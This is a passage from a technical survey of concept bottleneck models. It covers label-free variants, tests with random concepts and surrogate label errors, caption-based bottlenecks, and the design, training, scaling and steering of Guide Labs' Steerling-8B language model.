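"Label-free" therefore means free of human concept labels only. Someone still has to label the class of each training picture, and CLIP learned what a hooked beak looks like from pictures paired with text. In Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, the concept layer is still supervised with a label for each picture and concept, as in Koh and colleagues' model, but another model supplies the labels, which are cheap and sometimes unreliable. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using human labels where they exist in specialised fields such as medicine, because CLIP may lack the specialist knowledge.

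Even when labels are easy to obtain, the list of concepts is hard to change. Tan (2024) argues in *Explain via Any Concept* that users of these models can't revise the list without retraining, and proposes a bottleneck with an open vocabulary.

### Why random concepts do nearly as well

None of these accuracy figures shows that the concept labels are right. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random concept vectors nearly matched the accuracy of real ones on CIFAR-100 (see the section on conversion). They drew the concept layer's weights from a normal distribution, froze the layer and trained only the output layer. As they added more random concepts, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. The real concept models they compared included Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. They found the same pattern on birds, CIFAR-10 and artificial shapes.

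The explanation comes from a theorem called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. If one measures a set of points along enough random directions, the distances between the points stay nearly the same, and so does most of the information an output layer needs. The activations of trained networks also seem to lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. If the surface has *m* dimensions and the layer has *d* neurons, the number of random directions needed to preserve distances to within a fraction ε grows roughly as

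*m* log(*d*) / ε²

The number of directions needed depends mostly on the surface and hardly changes when the number of neurons doubles. A strongly curved surface needs more directions, and the output layer may have to be nonlinear to use them fully.

Tapli and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier, in March 2026. They noted that a linear concept layer followed by a linear output layer is equivalent to a single linear classifier. On 100 ImageNet classes, such a model was more than 85% accurate whether its concepts were random strings like "hboxpfschan" or terms from an article on Roman law. The choice of concepts still makes some difference if the concept layer discards useful information from the activations.

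### Concepts learned from other pictures

Since accuracy doesn't reveal a bad concept layer, Schmalwasser and colleagues looked for measures that do. For concepts learned from a separate dataset, they use a bound from research on transferring models between datasets:

*J*_task ≤ *J*_other + ½*d* + Ω + λ

*J*_task is the concept layer's average error on the task's pictures, and *J*_other is its error on the pictures it learned the concepts from. The divergence *d* measures how much the backbone's activations differ between the two sets of pictures. Ω accounts for the limited number of examples, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single concept layer could have on the two sets.

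To estimate *d*, the researchers train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and calculate 2(1 − 2*e*), where *e* is its error rate. If the classifier only guesses, *e* is 0.5 and the divergence is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.6. If a concept layer has an error of 0.02 on the example pictures, the upper bound on its error on the task's pictures would then be at least 0.82. The bound rules out very little, because the error of a yes-or-no concept can't exceed 1.

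The divergence is more useful for comparing possible sources of concept pictures. Its correlation with the change in concept error between datasets was above 0.9 on the artificial shapes and above 0.85 between the bird photographs and Broden. The divergence's main advantage is that calculating it requires no concept labels for the task's own pictures.

The team treats λ as negligible, assuming that a concept means the same thing in both datasets. That assumption is doubtful in some cases. For example, they had to match "upperparts" to "body" to compare the bird dataset with Broden.

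The earlier test on artificial shapes replaced the learned output layer with one that applied the true rule from concepts to classes. It was part of a larger comparison of concept layers trained on eight sets of labels.

| Labels used to train the concept layer | Agreement with those labels | Correct concepts on the task's pictures | Correct class, learned output layer | Correct class, true rule |
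|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task's own pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
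| DINOv3 (a newer vision model) | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, as in VLG-CBM | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With a learned output layer, all eight models look perfect or nearly so. Concept accuracy isn't a reliable guide either. A concept layer with 70% concept accuracy supported 99% class accuracy, while one with 77% supported only 21%. This is probably because the 70% layer's directions were nearly right, with an average cosine of 0.97 to the true ones, and only its boundary between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place. For the abstract patterns, the cosine was 0.47.

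### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In the lower half of the table, a concept layer trained on labels with 25% random errors got 98% of the true concepts right, far more than any layer trained on labels from other models. It agreed with only 75% of its training labels because most of the labels it disagreed with were wrong.

Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this with a condition on the errors. Suppose a linear concept layer has learned the surrogate labels *c̃* as well as it can. Whether training on the true labels *c** would still change it depends on

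E[(*c̃* − *c**) × *a*]

This is the labelling error multiplied by a neuron's activation *a* and averaged over the pictures. If this average is zero for every concept and neuron, the layer is as good as one trained on the true labels. That happens when all the labels are correct, but also when the errors are unrelated to the activations.

In a set of eight pictures, four show water, and a neuron has an activation of 1 for those four and 0 for the rest. If the labeller wrongly reports a boat in two of the water pictures, the average of activation times label error is (1 + 1)/8 = 0.25, and the concept layer learns to treat water as evidence of a boat. If the labeller instead reports one boat that isn't there and misses one that is, both in water pictures, the two mistakes cancel, the average is (1 − 1)/8 = 0, and the layer doesn't learn that false association.

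Randomly flipping labels doesn't quite meet this condition, because it makes the labels too low on average where the concept is present and too high where it is absent. But this mainly pulls the predicted probabilities towards 50% and, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, doesn't push them past it.

Errors made by other models are rarely this harmless. On the shapes, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated with particular activations. With the true rule, the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels reached 4% accuracy, compared with 2.8% for guessing. Its concept predictions were still 85% correct, perhaps because each picture shows only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a layer that nearly always predicts "absent" is usually right.

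The 4% is probably close to a worst case. Grounding DINO struggled to find most concepts in geometric shapes on a white background, which the team suggests is because it learned from natural images. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly, and those concepts remained faithful. Nobody has run the true-rule test on photographs, where no exact rule exists. On the bird photographs, the three models' errors correlated significantly with activations for the 50 attributes tested, but the reference was human labels, which also contain mistakes.

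The researchers propose using the correlation to choose between labelling models. On the shapes, Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so they prefer it. Yet its labels gave the worst result with the true rule, and DINOv3's gave the best. The differences in correlation are tiny, and the size of the errors matters too, so the correlation alone is a poor basis for the choice. The angle between learned and true directions was no better as a guide for surrogate labels. Its cosine was 0.02 both for the random errors, which did little harm, and for Grounding DINO's labels, which gave the worst result.

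These failures are separate from leakage. They can occur even if the output layer uses no hidden information, and leakage can occur even if the concept layer is accurate.

### Making accuracy depend on the concepts

Tapli and colleagues want accuracy to fall when the concepts are bad. They add a ReLU between two linear layers in the concept layer, so that the concept and output layers are no longer equivalent to a single linear layer. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes by about 25 percentage points, whereas it had made almost no difference in the linear version. The accuracy with irrelevant concepts was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the model's scores still contained much information about the classes.

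They also propose checking a concept list before training. A vision-language model scores each picture for every concept, and the method converts the 100 highest scores into shares that add up to 1. It then calculates the entropy of these shares, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 shares are equal.

| Concept list | 100 ImageNet classes | Birds | Scenes |
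|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

The relevant concepts came from GPT-3 for ImageNet and scenes, and from human-written attributes for birds. The check easily separates good lists from absurd ones on ImageNet and scenes, but on birds the attributes did only a little better than a list of concepts about Roman law. This may be due more to the vision-language model's poor recognition of bird anatomy than to the attributes.

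Neither remedy checks whether a particular score is right. The nonlinear concept layer still learns from a vision-language model's scores, so if that model mistakes water for a boat, the concept layer will learn the same mistake.

### Captions instead of a concept list

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses no concept list. A vision-language model is prompted to describe visible attributes such as colour, shape and texture, and writes several captions for each picture, usually five. A program replaces the names of classes and broader groups with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A separate text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone.

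The method identifies concepts last. It erases phrases from the captions, measures how much each erasure lowers the score of the correct class, and groups phrases with similar meanings. The concepts are therefore worded as in the captions, and nobody has to guess beforehand which ones will matter.

The model identified 76.9% of birds and 73.9% of ImageNet pictures, which is competitive with many image-based bottlenecks. It reached 84.2% on flowers, about ten points below the figure that Cagliyan and colleagues list for Label-free CBM. These comparisons are rough because the systems use different backbones. Replacing the original concept list in VLG-CBM with these concepts raised accuracy by about half a point or less. Given the results with random concepts, such a small gain is weak evidence that these concepts are better.

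To test interventions, the researchers took the 20 bird species the model most often got wrong and added the correct species' most important phrase to each caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. But choosing the phrase requires knowing the correct species, and they added it whether or not the photograph showed the feature it described. The result shows that the classifier responds to the text, but it doesn't show that a birdwatcher's corrections would help as much.

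Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction. The text classifier never receives the image and can't influence how the captions are written, which closes the channel that joint training opens. However, a caption can still reveal the class through wording that the censoring program doesn't recognise. The captioning model might also identify the species and then describe what such birds usually look like. The text classifier is a deep network, so a user can read its input but can't interpret its weights as they could those of a linear output layer.

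The captions are also another form of surrogate label. In the main quality check, a language model rated 92% of the concepts as suited to their class, compared with 86% of VLG-CBM's concepts. A concept can suit a species without being true of a particular photograph, so people would need to compare the captions with the photographs to test their accuracy.

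## A language model trained on labelled and unlabelled concepts

An image classifier chooses among a fixed set of classes, so a person or another model can try to list the concepts that matter. A language model might write a recipe, a proof or a piece of code, and no such list can cover everything it writes about. Designers of concept models for text have therefore used hybrids, which combine labelled concepts with unlabelled ones.

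### Two forerunners

In 2024, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and others introduced concept bottleneck generative models, which use concepts to generate new data instead of choosing a class. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as sending information to the output through both labelled concepts and an unlabelled channel. An extra loss pushes the unlabelled vectors to be perpendicular to the concept vectors, so that the channel doesn't duplicate the concepts.

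Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues used a similar combination in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). Their models (CB-LLMs) can classify or generate text. An earlier concept model for text needed several GPT-4 queries to label the concepts in each text, which limited it to samples of 250 texts. CB-LLMs don't need a language model to label each text, so they can handle datasets of more than 500,000 texts. Gao and colleagues explain that CB-LLMs also have an unlabelled channel, and that adversarial training removes information about the labelled concepts from it.

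The lists of concepts are still narrow. For example, ChatGPT supplied categories such as world, sport, business and technology for a set of news articles. *Concept Layers* (2025) argues that CB-LLMs remain tied to one task and depend on an outside language model for their concepts.

### Atlas

A general-purpose model needs a far longer list. The company Guide Labs built one for Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters (adjustable weights). Its labelling system, Atlas, has three stages:

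1. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, tags passages of text. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, usually of about 150 tokens, and the model wrote short tags for features such as topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the tags into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" end up together. Mistral rates the coherence of each group, and Atlas discards about 17,000 of them. Mistral then names the rest, and further steps merge near-duplicates.
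3. A smaller classifier learns from 2.3 million tagged chunks to predict the concepts in any text. It then labels the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 concepts. About 33,600 come from the tag groups, and the rest from fixed lists of tones, demographic references and categories relevant to AI alignment. Atlas works bottom-up, but Steerling's training starts from the finished list, as in a top-down method.

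These surrogate labels are fairly rough. Mistral, a language model, rated how well each label fitted its chunk, from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, while the classifier's predictions, which Steerling learns from, averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues counted any rating of 2 or more as a success. Mistral had also written the tags and named the concepts, but people who checked small samples from the first two stages gave ratings about 0.4 points higher, so Mistral's ratings weren't obviously too generous.

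The team also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words most overrepresented in its chunks. Nine people wrote a name for each list they saw and rated how clearly it formed a single concept. The raters found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and noise in 17%.

In a second round, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

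| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

This is a good result for Atlas, especially since the people had named the same word lists used for the ratings, while Mistral had worked from tags. But the test covers only 34 concepts and compares names with words, so it can't show whether Steerling detects the concepts correctly.

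### Three parts of a hidden state

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. It learns by filling in hidden tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens that all start out hidden. For each position, its last ordinary layer produces a list of 4,096 activations, called the hidden state *h*. The concept module splits this into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + ε

The first part, *k̂*, is a sum over the 33,732 known concepts. Each concept has a learned vector *K*ᵢ, which is multiplied by a score *k*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The second part, *û*, is a similar sum over 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels. The residual ε is whatever remains.

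The output layer also has a vector *W* for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's score, or logit, is *h* · *W*. Because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products,

*h* · *W* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *W*) + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ · *W*) + ε · *W*

Each term in the first two sums is one concept's contribution. These contributions don't need to be estimated, because every number in the formula is available when the model runs.

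Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 2), and the model is choosing between "pan", whose vector is (2, 1), and "pill", whose vector is (−1, 3). The known concepts are cooking, whose vector is (2, 1), and medicine, whose vector is (−1, 2). The one discovered concept has the vector (1, 1).

| Part | Score | Score × vector | Contribution to "pan" | Contribution to "pill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
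| Cooking | 0.9 | (1.8, 0.9) | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Medicine | 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Discovered concept | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Residual | – | (0.5, 0.1) | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | – | (3, 2) | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The totals match the dot products of (3, 2) with the two word vectors. If these were the only possible words, the model would give "pan" a probability of 99%, and cooking would be the main reason.

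As in a linear concept bottleneck, *K*ᵢ · *W* gives each pair of concept and word a fixed weight. But the known concepts form about 3.4 billion such pairs, compared with 22,400 in Koh and colleagues' bird model. To keep explanations short, the finished model uses only the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and 128 discovered ones at each position.

### Four losses

The main training loss rewards correct predictions of the hidden tokens. Three more losses shape the concept module.

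The concept loss compares the known scores with Atlas's labels. Atlas labels whole chunks rather than individual tokens, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once in the chunk, 1 − Π(1 − *k*), where *k* is each token's score for the concept. If three tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss treats every concept that Atlas didn't assign as absent, although Atlas never checks for absence.

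The reconstruction loss trains *û* to match the hidden state minus the vectors of the labelled concepts. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between *k̂* and *û*, which makes the discovered concepts less likely to repeat the known ones.

Early in training, the output layer receives the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones. The share of labelled concepts it receives falls to half during pretraining (1.2 trillion tokens) and then to zero during mid-training (150 billion tokens). The model therefore starts close to independent training, which limits leakage, and ends up using only its own predictions. Dropout on the residual keeps the model from relying on it entirely.

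### The cost of the module

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small penalty that doesn't grow with the model. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained small diffusion models and small ordinary models that predict the next token, both with and without the concept module. For each amount of compute, they estimated the lowest loss achievable at any model size.

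Ten times more compute reduced this loss by about 13% for ordinary models without the module and 15% for those with it. For diffusion models, the reductions were 11% and 15%. The extra loss from the module therefore showed no sign of growing with compute. The team acknowledges that the faster improvement with the module is probably an artefact, because the smallest models with it do unusually badly. Every model has the same long list of concepts, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's.

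The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" the team reports. The listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without the module, a factor of about 17, and from 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ with it, a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, and its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 forecast from the small diffusion models with the module. The team didn't train a matching model without the module, so the fixed tax is plausible but unmeasured at Steerling's size.

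Keeping the drop in performance small also depends on keeping the residual. Ismail and colleagues had described a stricter design in which only known and discovered concepts reached the output, and reported that its learning curves almost overlapped with those of ordinary models. But when Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, its loss was clearly worse from the start. Its accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages was about 31%, versus 36% with the residual. They considered this drop too large and kept the residual, which makes Steerling a hybrid instead of a strict bottleneck.

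Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times more compute. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Base model | Average of seven tests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 48.2% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 65.4% | 48.7% |
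| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 64.3% | 46.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 63.7% | 67.5% |

Steerling's average is about 11% below the mean of the other six models. Its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes from the two mathematics tests, for which mid-training had added material. On the other five tests, Steerling averages 61.8%, compared with 64.0% for Llama 2 and 64.3% for DeepSeek. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, about a quarter below the mean of five similar models.

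These comparisons don't isolate how much the concept module lowers performance, because the models also differ in compute, data and training method. Some of Steerling's weaknesses have other known causes. For example, its MMLU score fell during the second half of pretraining, when the training schedule hid most of the input, and recovered during mid-training, when less was hidden.

### Measuring the concepts

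Madsen and colleagues track four measures: the concept loss, the independence loss, how much of each word's score comes from the concepts, and whether each known concept promotes suitable words. For the last measure, called known concept alignment, they have Mistral rate from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matches the words the concept promotes most.

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
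|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share from concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Known concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

In the small models, all four measures improved with more compute. Concept detection and independence improved mainly with model size, and alignment mainly with the amount of training text. Bigger models in this range don't seem to become harder to interpret, at least by these measures. Ismail and colleagues had found that concept detection stayed flat as models grew, but they used a different measure.

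The trends are less reliable as forecasts for Steerling-8B. From compute alone, the team predicted a concept share of 91.5% and an alignment of 3.87, both slightly better than the actual results. They also predicted an independence loss of 2.16, which was worse than the actual 1.55 after mid-training. A second forecast, which accounted for model size and training text separately, was too low at 0.62.

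A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that Steerling detects the right concepts, because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. Atlas's classifier assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its final test. At that rate, a model that gave all 33,732 concepts the same small probability, whatever the text, would have a loss of about 0.0023.

The residual accounts for the remaining share, 12.4% after mid-training and 10.7% after instruction tuning. The team calculates each share by dividing the contribution's absolute size by the sum of all three absolute sizes. For "pan" in the example, the concepts' share is (4.5 + 2.4)/8.0, or 86%. The concepts' share can be high even when their contributions cancel. If the known concepts add 5 to a word's score, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 91%, although the final score equals the residual's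 contribution.

The reported share also combines known and discovered concepts. Known concepts are listed by name, but users have to work out what discovered ones mean. A prediction that relies almost entirely on discovered concepts would therefore count as well explained even if nobody had named them.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names these concepts from the words they promote most. Examples include British spellings, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's representations, while known concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model rated both kinds about equally crisp, at 7 to 8 out of 10.

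Such names may miss what activates a concept. The discovered concepts may also be hard to identify individually. To save memory, the model builds all 101,196 of their vectors from 256 shared directions, so many different combinations of concepts can produce nearly the same *û*. Madsen and colleagues argue that fixing the concept list before training keeps explanations comparable between training runs. That applies to the known concepts, but no list keeps the discovered ones the same from run to run.

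### Steering

Madsen and colleagues tested steering with 72 random concepts by adding each concept's vector to the model's activations. They used Mistral to rate each text from 0 to 2 for containing the concept and, separately, for quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, pretrained model | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
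| Prompting, pretrained model | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, pretrained model | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. About a third of the concepts in the pretrained model never became active, however strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. The researchers attribute this to the model having been trained without added vectors.

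They therefore included steering in mid-training. One new loss rewarded a high score for the added concept, and another rewarded the words most associated with it. In a controlled comparison over 10 billion tokens, this raised the overall score from 1.09 to 1.19 and left results on five standard tests almost unchanged. Training with steering can make a concept easier to control, which building the concept module into the model did not reliably do by itself.

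Even then, steering only matched the earlier result for prompting, and the table has no prompting result for the improved model. In AxBench, prompting was also better than steering with directions found after training.

### Exact contributions and doubtful meanings

A concept's contribution can be calculated exactly even when its name doesn't fully describe the information it carries. Madsen and colleagues accept this and give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. This is leakage, and none of their four measures tests for it within a known concept's score.

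The formula would be exact even with meaningless concepts, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Suppose someone replaced the cooking vector in the example with an arbitrary one, (−1, 1), and kept the score of 0.9. "Cooking" would contribute −0.9 to "pan" instead of 4.5, the residual's contribution would rise from 1.1 to 6.5, and the total would still be 8.0.

The average alignment of 3.77 is moderate evidence about the concepts' meaning. It lies between "partially represent the concept", with significant off-topic words, and "mostly represent the concept", with minor noise. Arbitrary vectors would probably do much worse, but alignment measures the words a concept promotes. It doesn't show whether "cooking" gets a high score only in texts about cooking. To test that, people would have to label new texts and compare their labels with Steerling's scores.

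### The layers before the module

The concept module shows how the last hidden state leads to a word, but not how the earlier layers produced that hidden state. Steerling has 32 of these layers, and about 96% of its parameters lie outside the module. If Steerling gets a sum wrong, the module might show that "arithmetic" contributed to the answer without showing which step went wrong. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

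Ismail and colleagues offer two further tools. The first estimates how much each input token affected the output by gradually replacing it with the mask token. The mask token marked missing information throughout Steerling's training, so it is a more natural baseline than a list of zeros. The team also uses this method to find which input tokens activated a concept, but it doesn't show the computation in between. The second tool retrieves training texts similar to the output, though the team doesn't claim that those texts caused it.

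### Training for the appearance of interpretability

The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises a different worry, that the model could learn to look interpretable without the named concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This could happen because Steerling's training rewards scores that match human-readable labels.

This worry is more serious than the word "bottleneck" suggests. According to the equations, the three parts add up to the original hidden state in normal use, so the output layer receives exactly what it would have received without the module. Removing the module from the finished model would not change the text it produces. The concepts influence the model mainly through training, when dropout and substituted labels disturb the sum and force the earlier layers to adapt.

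For the same reason, correcting a concept score works only if the residual stays at its old value. Setting cooking to zero in the example would then lower the score for "pan" from 8.0 to 3.5. Recalculating the residual would raise it by 4.5 and cancel the correction. An ordinary concept bottleneck doesn't have this problem. Gao and colleagues still count models with such side channels as interpretable by design, but say these models give up some fidelity in exchange for capability.

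Alignment is a better test of whether the labels shape the concept vectors than the other three measures. Those can't show this, because training directly targets the concept and independence losses and indirectly encourages a high concept share. No pretraining loss trains a concept to promote words that match its name, yet alignment reached 3.73 before steering training began. In a small experiment, it stalled at about 2.6 when the substituted labels were phased out completely during pretraining, compared with about 3.7 when half of them remained. Without the labels, the model would evidently have developed different concept vectors.
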